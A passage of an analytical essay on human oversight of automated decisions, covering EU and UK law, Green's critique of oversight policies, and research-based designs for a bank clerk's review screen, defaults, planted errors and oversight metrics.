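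Sometimes it is unclear what the overseer should have decided. Laux and Ruschemeier take an example from Langer and colleagues, in which the provider of a hiring system promises that the system will select every group at no less than 80% of the rate of the most successful group. The system invites three of ten women and four of ten men to interview, a ratio of 75%, which misses the provider's target. But inviting one more woman would make the rates equal, so a reviewer could reasonably see no unfairness, and EU discrimination law doesn't bind the reviewer to the provider's figure. Before a court could find that the reviewer accepted the list because of automation bias, it would have to decide whether accepting the list was a mistake.

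The duty could also cause wrongful overrides. Because Article 14 mentions automation bias but not algorithm aversion, providers have an incentive to make overseers doubt the system. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the legislators may have chosen to tolerate some human error to keep people in charge. That choice can harm the people affected, because a clerk who overrides too readily can leave more errors than the system would have made alone.

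They propose that the Act's technical standards refer to current research on how people work with AI, including research on biases other than automation bias. Testing each oversight arrangement experimentally would be the most rigorous approach, but they doubt that legislators will require such costly tests for every high-risk system.

Even full compliance with the AI Act might not satisfy the GDPR. On Laux and Ruschemeier's reading of SCHUFA, a bank could train its clerks about automation bias and let them override the AI system, but still rely on it so heavily that its refusals count as automated decisions.

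### Green's case against oversight rules

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 policy documents, of which 23 were proposed or enacted laws. They include the GDPR, a Canadian requirement that humans make the final decisions when federal agencies use high-risk AI, and a Washington State law requiring "meaningful human review" of some decisions that use facial recognition. His argument runs as follows:

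1. These policies permit governments to use algorithms as long as a person oversees individual decisions.
2. This protects the public only if the person can do what the policy expects, such as catching mistakes.
3. The vast majority of research suggests that people can't do this reliably.
4. So the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable without fixing them, and let agencies and vendors pass the blame to front-line staff.

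Green proposes that an agency first justify in writing why an algorithm is suitable for the decision and give evidence that the planned human oversight works. The agency could use the algorithm only after the public had reviewed and approved the justification. Green also argues that an agency shouldn't use an algorithm that violates fundamental rights, even with an overseer.

Laux and Ruschemeier share Green's concern about evidence but would keep the duty of oversight and make it effective. This answers Green only if courts can tell whether oversight is effective, which Laux and Ruschemeier admit is difficult. Green's proposal has the advantage that the agency must produce its evidence before anyone is harmed, and nobody has to reconstruct a clerk's state of mind afterwards. But the agency writes the justification, and the public may approve a bad one.

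Another reply is that the third step is too general. Child-welfare workers in Allegheny County caught many of the scores that a fault had made too low, partly because they had information the tool lacked. This supports testing each arrangement, as Green recommends, rather than assuming that oversight will fail.

The argument is also limited in scope, because Green defines human oversight as judgment at the moment an algorithm makes a specific decision. A right to contest a refusal works differently, because an applicant who appeals can give the reviewer payslips that the system did not have.

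The fourth step also needs separate evidence. A policy's wording can show that having an overseer makes an algorithm permissible, but showing that agencies adopt worse algorithms as a result would require comparing them with similar agencies that have no such policy.

### The UK's test of "meaningful human involvement"

The UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced the country's version of Article 22 with rules that took full effect on 5 February 2026. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The rules don't define "meaningful", but anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, the automated evaluation of personal characteristics. A minister can specify by regulation what does or doesn't count as meaningful human involvement.

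Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes a shift from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system of safeguards. The main remaining prohibition concerns sensitive data, such as health records. The Public Law Project's *Written evidence for the Data (Use and Access) Bill Public Bill Committee* objected that, where no sensitive data is involved, people would lose their right not to have a computer make significant decisions about them without meaningful human involvement.

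After a solely automated refusal, the bank must tell the applicant about the decision and let her respond, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. These safeguards don't apply if a clerk was meaningfully involved in the decision, so adding a clerk can leave the applicant with fewer rights. The difference may be small in the public sector. LOTI and Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report on automated decisions in the UK, notes that other laws often require human review and transparency there. It also advises that review be timely, competent and more than a token gesture.

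The Act has a weaker test for the intelligence services. There, a decision is "entirely automated" only if the process lacks "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". A veto provides that opportunity even if nobody uses it. The two tests would probably classify the four states of a clerk with a veto as follows:

| What the clerk did | Ordinary test | Intelligence services' test |
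|---|---|---|
| Checked the file and agreed | Not solely automated | Not entirely automated |
| Agreed without checking | Probably solely automated | Not entirely automated |
| Suspected a mistake but kept quiet | Unclear | Not entirely automated |
| Never noticed the case | Solely automated | Not entirely automated |

The third case is unclear under the ordinary test because the clerk thought about the file, but this had no effect on the decision. Future regulations or guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, could settle the point. The office published draft guidance for consultation on 31 March 2026.

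## Designing the choice between accepting and intervening

EU law requires oversight of high-risk AI to be effective, but mostly leaves banks and software companies to decide what an overseer sees, clicks and writes down. Each of these details affects a different cause of error. Most improvements also have a drawback, usually extra time or more wrongful overrides.

### Which outcome is the default

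Airline pilots generally prefer automation that needs their approval before it acts, because it keeps them in control. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, tested how well this approach works. Thirty Boeing 757 pilots each flew eight simulated descents while air traffic control sent them clearances (instructions such as a new altitude). Each descent contained a conflict that should have made the pilot withhold consent or step in.

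In some conflicts, called goal conflicts, the clearance itself was wrong. *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* (Olson and Sarter, 1999) gives the example of an instruction to descend to an altitude above the aircraft. In others, called implementation conflicts, the automation carried out a sensible clearance in a way the pilot didn't expect.

The pilots often missed the conflicts, especially under time pressure, and let the wrong actions go ahead. They did worst when the automation did more than they expected. *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2001) explains that in some aircraft, for example, entering a new runway also deletes the altitude limits for the approach. Pilots who don't expect the deletion have no reason to look for it. In one simulator study, nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened the page that revealed an error still missed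 it, because the page was full of similar-looking numbers.

Distrusting the automation did not replace checking it. Olson (1999), in *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, found that low trust in the automation and high trust in air traffic control both contributed to poor detection.

The experiment shows that consent is worth little when people don't know what they are consenting to. If approving a loan refusal also cancels the applicant's overdraft, the clerk's screen should show this next to the button. All the pilots worked under management by consent, so the experiment can't show whether a veto would have been better.

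A bank can choose a default by comparing the average losses on cases that nobody reviews. Let *r* be the share of the system's choices that are wrong, and let *A* and *B* again be the losses from a wrongful acceptance and a wrongful override. If the system's choice takes effect by default, the average loss is *rA*. If the opposite takes effect, the average loss is (1 − *r*)*B*. The system's choice is therefore the better default when *r* is below *B*/(*A* + *B*). If 2% of freezes are wrong, the account should stay open by default only if a mistaken freeze does more than 49 times as much harm as a missed theft.

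That ratio depends on whether the bank can undo a mistake and how much damage it does by waiting, which suggests a rough rule:

| | A wrong AI choice is easy to undo | A wrong AI choice is hard to undo |
|---|---|---|
| **Waiting does little damage** | Veto, or an active choice if clerks have time to read | Approval before action |
| **Waiting does serious damage** | Veto, with a fast way to reverse | A limited, temporary step, then approval |

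A suspected theft can belong in the bottom right cell, because a thief may empty the account within minutes and an innocent customer may miss a rent payment. The bank could block only payments to new recipients for an hour while a clerk reads the file.

Under an *active choice*, nothing takes effect until the clerk picks one of two answers. This leaves no default that the clerk might be reluctant to change, and it prevents someone who never saw the case from accepting the decision. But the clerk can still answer without reading the case. The testers who supervised coding agents had to answer every prompt, yet they approved most of the dangerous commands. Unanswered cases also pile up, which for a loan applicant is much the same as a refusal, so each case needs a deadline after which it goes to someone else.

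### Equal effort for accepting and overriding

Effort affects an overseer's decision only when one answer takes more of it than the other. If accepting costs the clerk *a* units of effort and overriding costs *o*, the clerk should override when

*p* > (*B* + *o* − *a*) / (*A* + *B*),

where *p* is the probability that the system is wrong in this case. With both losses at 10, an override form that costs 4 units raises the threshold from 0.50 to 0.70. If accepting costs 4 units too, the threshold returns to 0.50.

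The best evidence comes from the emissions experiment, in which requiring extra typing for corrections reduced both correct and wrongful overrides. Making it as easy to override as to accept should therefore increase both kinds of override. This will help where clerks hold back good objections, but it will do harm where most of their objections are bad.

Making overriding easier usually takes less staff time than making accepting harder. Adding ten seconds to each of 1,000 acceptances takes almost three hours of clerks' time. The work that follows an override also makes overriding harder. Olson cites a survey in which more than three-quarters of the problems that pilots reported with overriding automation concerned reprogramming it, not taking manual control. A clerk who overrides the AI's refusal of a loan likewise has to work out what to do instead. The screen could offer "grant", "offer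 a smaller loan" and "ask for another payslip", and another team could make any phone calls.

Even when accepting and overriding a decision take the same number of clicks, overriding can take more work, because a clerk can accept a refusal without reading the file but can hardly write a sensible objection without reading it.

### A judgment before the AI's answer

One way to make people read is to hide the AI's answer until they have given their own. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this and two other ways to interrupt quick agreement, calling all three *cognitive forcing*. Their 199 online participants chose which ingredients to replace to reduce the carbohydrates in a meal. Some had to answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked.

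Taken together, these designs made people less likely to follow wrong suggestions than showing an explanation alone did. The comparison doesn't show how much of the benefit came from answering first. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most. The designs helped people who enjoy analytical thinking more than those who don't. According to Harvard's engineering school, Buçinca's research group had already found that people accept wrong suggestions even when they could have reached the right answer alone.

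In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues isolated the effect of answering before seeing an AI's findings. Nineteen veterinary radiologists looked for abnormalities in X-rays. Some recorded a provisional answer first, while others saw the AI's findings from the start. Surprisingly, those who answered first took no longer. They agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and found it less useful. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion.

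In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (2024), Agudo, Liberal and colleagues had people judge fictional defendants with an AI's support. Incorrect support reduced their accuracy, but less so when they made their own judgment before seeing it.

The two results are compatible, because anything that makes people follow the AI less will help in the cases it gets wrong. The veterinary study points to the risk in the cases it gets right. For example, if answering first made clerks 5 percentage points more likely to override, whether or not the system was right, and 20 of 1,000 freezes were mistakes, clerks would correct one more mistake and overturn 49 more sound freezes.

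A bank should therefore ask clerks for a first judgment where the system errs often or where wrongful acceptances do much more harm than wrongful overrides. Elsewhere it could ask for one on a random tenth of cases, which would also show how clerks decide without the AI. *DOCUEVAL* (2025) describes a document-review tool that waits until reviewers have finished their own evaluation, then shows it beside the AI's and highlights the differences so they can concentrate on the points in dispute. A first judgment may also protect the overseer, since mock jurors were more lenient towards radiologists who had first read the scan without AI.

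A more radical design leaves out the recommendation and gives evidence for and against each possible answer. In *From Evidence to Decision* (2024), people estimated house prices with different kinds of help. Those who saw a recommendation used the details of the house to check whether the recommendation was reliable. One participant rejected a prediction because the model had overlooked the building's age. Those who had to explore possible answers themselves drew on the AI's evidence more often. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) notes that this approach takes more mental effort and suits decisions that are important but infrequent, so it is a poor fit for a clerk who handles hundreds of files a day.

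### Reasons for agreeing, and accountability for accuracy

Banks commonly ask for a reason only when a clerk overrides the system, which makes agreeing easier and implies that only disagreement needs defending. Requiring a reason for either decision removes this difference, and should also reveal when a clerk has nothing to say about the file.

The reason has to come from the file, such as "rent and existing loans take 70% of take-home pay", so that another person can check it. "The model gave a low score" only repeats the recommendation. None of the experiments on accountability tested written reasons for agreement on their own, so it is a reasonable guess that they help. If the measure fails, it will most likely be because clerks paste the same sentence into every file. They may also write down reasons that sound right, much as pilots remembered signs of an engine fire when no such signs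 had appeared.

The evidence is better for making people answerable for their accuracy. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick made some students accountable for how they performed in a simulated flight task. Those accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors. Making professional pilots accountable had no significant effect, perhaps because they already expect to answer for a flight. Clerks who know that nobody ever checks an accepted refusal are probably more like the students than the pilots.

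An overseer's accountability can affect whether they look for unfairness in an AI's decisions. In Chan's (2026) *Preference for Explainable AI*, participants acted as lenders and used an AI that predicted who would default. When their bonuses depended on repayment, they wanted the predictions but avoided the explanations, which might have revealed that the AI penalised women or non-White borrowers. They avoided explanations less when these appeared to be purely financial. A bank that rewards clerks only for loans that perform well could similarly teach them not to look for unfair refusals. It should assess clerks on a sample of decisions that includes refused applicants, and judge each decision by what the clerk could have known.

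Reviewers' pay and workload need to match their instructions. A clerk whose manager praises accuracy but counts finished files will focus on finishing files. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* warns against requiring a human in the loop without rethinking compensation and accountability.

### Practice with failures

Telling people that a system makes mistakes has had mixed results, so researchers have also let people experience the mistakes. In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had 24 participants run a simulated process-control system with an aid that diagnosed faults. During training, some participants saw the aid make a few wrong diagnoses, while others only heard that it might fail.

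The researchers recorded which readings participants opened before accepting a diagnosis. Those who had encountered failures during training checked more of the information they needed, but still not all of it. This improvement is more convincing than a change in what people say about trust because the researchers observed the checking directly. But the study had only 24 participants, too few to show much about how many wrong diagnoses the training would prevent.

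Training should continue after the first week. Olson reports that pilots with 600 to 1,500 hours in their current aircraft were the least likely to notice when an automated system mishandled a clearance. He suggests that they had forgotten some of their initial training but didn't yet have enough experience to make up for it. He also recommends cheap desktop simulators, since time in a full simulator is scarce. A bank can provide ongoing training more easily because it can turn the previous month's real mistakes into practice files.

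Planted errors extend this practice into ordinary work. Airport security software similarly inserts pictures of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags. In a bank, the system would occasionally show a clerk an invented file with a wrong recommendation, then reveal the error after the clerk had answered. Clerks need this feedback because they otherwise hardly ever learn that they have accepted a mistaken refusal. Planting 20 errors among 1,000 freezes that already contain 20 would also make errors about twice as common, and people are better at spotting things they find more often.

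A planted error should be hard to recognise as a plant but possible to catch. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) describes a careful method in which each wrong recommendation breaks exactly one of the user's stated requirements, and the evidence always includes a passage that reveals the violation. Without such evidence, accepting the error doesn't show carelessness, as when a clerk accepts a loan refusal and the payslip that contradicts it is missing from the file. The overseers in the paper's experiment were AI models, so its results don't show how clerks would behave, but the method would work for clerks too.

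Planted files take up clerks' time and reduce their goodwill somewhat. Managers should tell clerks that planted files exist and make sure that no planted decision can reach a real customer. They should also avoid punishing single misses, or clerks will put their effort into spotting the planted files.

### Fewer decisions, with a way to stop and reverse

The most obvious way to help a tired overseer is to ask for fewer decisions. In workshops run by Faas and colleagues, participants had 20 minutes to check an AI's marks for two exercises with 41 student answers each, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer anyway and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier when they focused on borderline marks or on weaknesses they knew the AI had. These are participants' impressions, and the workshops were not designed to measure how many errors they caught.

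Arithmetic supports them if the system can roughly identify the decisions it is likely to get wrong. The clerk who catches 80% of mistaken freezes and overturns 5% of correct ones left 53 errors instead of 20 after reviewing all 1,000 freezes. Suppose the clerk instead reviews only the 100 freezes about which the system is least certain, and these include 14 of the 20 mistakes.

| | All 1,000 reviewed | Least certain 100 reviewed |
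|---|---|---|
| Mistakes that nobody reviewed | 0 | 6 |
| Mistakes that the clerk missed | 4 | 3 |
| Correct freezes that the clerk overturned | 49 | 4 |
| **Errors left** | **53** | **13** |

The clerk is no more skilful than before, but now does some good and can spend ten times as long on each file. Leaving cases out of human review when the AI is confident can help. According to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, when an AI was very confident, fact-checkers who could see its confidence score did worse than the AI alone. They sometimes overrode it even when it gave a statement a 95% chance of being true.

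The drawback of sorting cases by confidence is that nobody reviews six of the mistakes. If the system is often confident and wrong, sorting this way will hide its worst errors, so the bank should add a random sample of confident cases to the queue.

Overseers can also decide on a whole plan or rule instead of a single case. People who used a coding agent, for example, rejected its plans far more often than its individual requests. At the bank, reviewers could decide on a lending rule each month after seeing how it would have treated 500 past applicants. This could reveal that the system refuses one group unusually often. Gaube and colleagues call such work *systemic oversight*, and distinguish it from correcting single outputs in real time. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) also goes beyond approvals, and treats steering, monitoring and auditing afterwards as three practices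 for overseeing AI agents. However, a larger decision does more damage when it is wrong, and reviewers may never see the applicant whose circumstances the rule doesn't fit.

If people approve fewer decisions, they need a reliable way to stop the system. Olson describes a 1994 crash in which the copilot of an Airbus A300 approaching Nagoya accidentally switched on a mode that makes the aircraft climb away from the runway. The pilots kept trying to land, but the design didn't let them overpower the autopilot by pushing on the controls, and they couldn't work out what it was doing. The aircraft stalled and 264 people died. A stop control should therefore work for someone who knows only that something is wrong. It should also be narrow enough that people aren't afraid to use it. A clerk who can pause refusals for self-employed applicants will act sooner than one who can only halt all lending.

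Reversing a decision after it takes effect protects the person only if it restores what they lost. Unfreezing an account doesn't make up for a missed rent payment unless the bank also pays the late fee and writes to the landlord. People may also be less careful about accepting a decision they can easily reverse, like the writers who accepted an AI's words because they could edit them later.

### Explanations that make wrong advice more persuasive

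Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, reported research that found that an AI's explanations suppressed "productive overrides", in which a person correctly rejects a flawed recommendation. People often propose explanations for the opposite reason, to help the overseer spot bad reasoning.

The research Wright quotes is a field experiment. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) presented an earlier version at a conference as *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*. In the experiment, 228 people made 3,002 decisions on whether 48 entries to a health innovation competition should advance. Some worked alone, some saw a recommendation to pass or reject the entry, and some saw the recommendation with a written rationale. Wright calls all 228 experienced evaluators, but the Harvard Business School AI Institute says that 72 were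 experts and 156 were non-expert community screeners.

In both versions of the paper, people who saw the written explanations were more likely to follow the AI than those who saw only its recommendation, especially when it advised rejection, but they made no better decisions. The conference version found that both groups made better decisions than people working without AI, while the later version found an improvement only for those who saw the recommendation without an explanation.

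The recommendation had a much larger influence than the explanation. According to Okoone, a technology services company that summarised the later version, agreement with the AI was roughly 75% in both AI groups and 54% among people who worked alone. Explanations seem to have mattered mainly for rejections. They led people to reject more ideas that a panel of four experts would have advanced, but also to advance fewer that the panel would have rejected. Part of the effect was therefore stricter judgment, which a fraud team might want even if an innovation competition doesn't. An "error" here means disagreement with the panel, since nobody yet knows which ideas will succeed.

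*The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2024), an early draft, found that people who engaged more deeply with the AI's recommendations on objective criteria overruled it more often, especially when it gave explanations. Explanations may help people who study them but mislead those who skim. It may also be that the people who studied them were already more careful.

Explanations can also increase overrides. In Chan's lending experiment, participants were more likely to reject the AI's profit-maximising recommendation when an explanation revealed that it penalised women or non-White borrowers. That explanation gave people a fact to object to, whereas a fluent summary of an idea's weaknesses gives them reasons to agree with the AI.

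Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* suggests that people engage with an explanation when it is simpler than the task. If a paragraph about affordability takes as long to verify as the whole application, few clerks will verify it. A clerk needs only a moment to check "Monthly income used: £0" against a payslip for £2,400 shown beside it.

### Measuring oversight without rewarding overrides

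Setting a target for overrides is a poor way to prevent rubber-stamping, because a clerk can meet it without reviewing any cases. With a 5% target, a clerk could override 50 of 1,000 freezes at random. If 20 of the 1,000 were mistakes, the clerk would on average correct one of them and overturn 49 sound freezes, leaving the bank with 68 errors instead of 20. A target for low override rates is no better, since a clerk can meet it by doing nothing. Even without a target, the rate should change whenever the system improves or the mix of cases shifts, so a steady rate may be a bad sign.

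A bank needs two figures together, *H* (the share of errors that the clerk catches) and *F* (the share of correct choices that the clerk overturns), both measured on cases where it knows the right answer. With these, it can estimate how much harm the clerk prevents per case, compared with leaving the system alone:

net benefit = *rHA* − (1 − *r*)*FB*

The first term is the harm the clerk prevents by correcting errors, and the second is the harm the clerk adds by making new ones. For the clerk with *H* at 80% and *F* at 5%, the result for 1,000 freezes is 16*A* − 49*B*, which is negative if the two losses are equal. If a mistaken freeze does ten times as much harm as a missed theft, the clerk prevents much more harm than they add. Setting *A* and *B* is a judgment about customers' interests, so the bank should record who made it and why.

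The bank can measure *H* with planted errors. To measure *F*, it also needs planted cases in which the system is right. Without them, a clerk could score perfectly by rejecting every file that looks like a test. Independent reviewers can supplement both figures by judging a random sample of real acceptances and overrides without knowing what the system or the clerk decided. Reviewing only complaints would distort the result, because people rarely complain about decisions in their favour.

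Estimates for individual clerks will be rough. If the true detection rate is about 80%, measuring it to within ten percentage points takes about 60 planted errors, or three months at one per working day. Measuring a 5% rate of wrongful overrides to within two points takes about 450 correct cases. The figures are better suited to comparing screens or teams than to ranking clerks.

Neither figure covers mistakes that nobody thought to plant in the tests. A clerk may catch every misread payslip but never notice that the system treats maternity leave as unemployment. This is one reason to keep using complaints and aggregate checks alongside the tests.

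### Redesigning the loan clerk's screen

Suppose the bank's loan system still sends each refusal after an hour unless the clerk stops it. The screen shows an applicant's credit score and the word "refuse". Two hundred files arrive in an hour, and stopping a refusal opens a form with eight boxes.

On the new screen, the application and payslips appear first. For a random tenth of files, and for every file the system rates as uncertain, the clerk chooses "can afford it", "can't afford it" or "not sure" before going on. The system's recommendation then appears with the figures it is based on, each next to its source document. If the income figure differs from the payslip, the screen marks the difference.

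Two buttons of the same size, "refuse" and "grant", appear below, and neither is preselected. The clerk must write one sentence about the applicant's circumstances to choose either. A third button sends the file to a colleague, who isn't shown what the first clerk thought. If nobody answers within a day, the file automatically moves to another clerk.

Since a clerk can check only 30 files an hour, the bank would need nearly seven clerks to check its 200 refusals. If it won't pay for them, it should review the uncertain files and a sample of the rest, and openly treat the remaining refusals as automated decisions. In the EU, it could do this only if an Article 22 exception applies. But an applicant who knows that a computer refused her can ask a person to reconsider, which helps her more than having a clerk confirm the refusal after an eighteen-second check.

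Each change should have an effect that the bank can check:

| Change | What should change | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| No default, with a one-day deadline | No refusal goes out because a clerk failed to notice it | Applicants waiting longer |
| A judgment before the recommendation | Clerks catch more planted errors | More correct refusals overturned |
| Equal effort and a reason for either answer | Clerks act on doubts they used to suppress | Identical sentences in many files |
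| Figures beside their sources | Clerks catch more misread documents | Less attention to facts that the screen doesn't show |
| Thirty files an hour | Clerks open the payslips and catch more errors late in the day | Managers quietly raising the quota |
| Planted files, with feedback | Clerks keep checking when real errors are rare | Clerks learning to recognise the fakes |
| A pause for one type of refusal | Fewer people affected by a repeated fault | Sound decisions stuck behind the pause |
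| Refused applications stay open for 30 days at the original interest rate | Applicants can recover from a mistaken refusal | Clerks relying on appeals to catch errors |

The bank shouldn't introduce all the changes at once, because it couldn't tell which one had worked. It could give one change, such as a new screen, to half of its clerks, chosen at random, and send both halves the same mix of planted files. Detecting a rise from 60% to 80% in the errors caught would take about 80 planted errors in each half, or more if the clerks differ greatly. With ten clerks in each half and two planted errors per clerk each week, the test would take a month. If the clerks with the new screen catch more errors without overturning more correct refusals, they have become better at telling mistaken refusals from correct ones. If they do more of both, they may just have become more willing to object, and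 the bank has to decide whether preventing mistaken refusals is worth the extra loans that go wrong.
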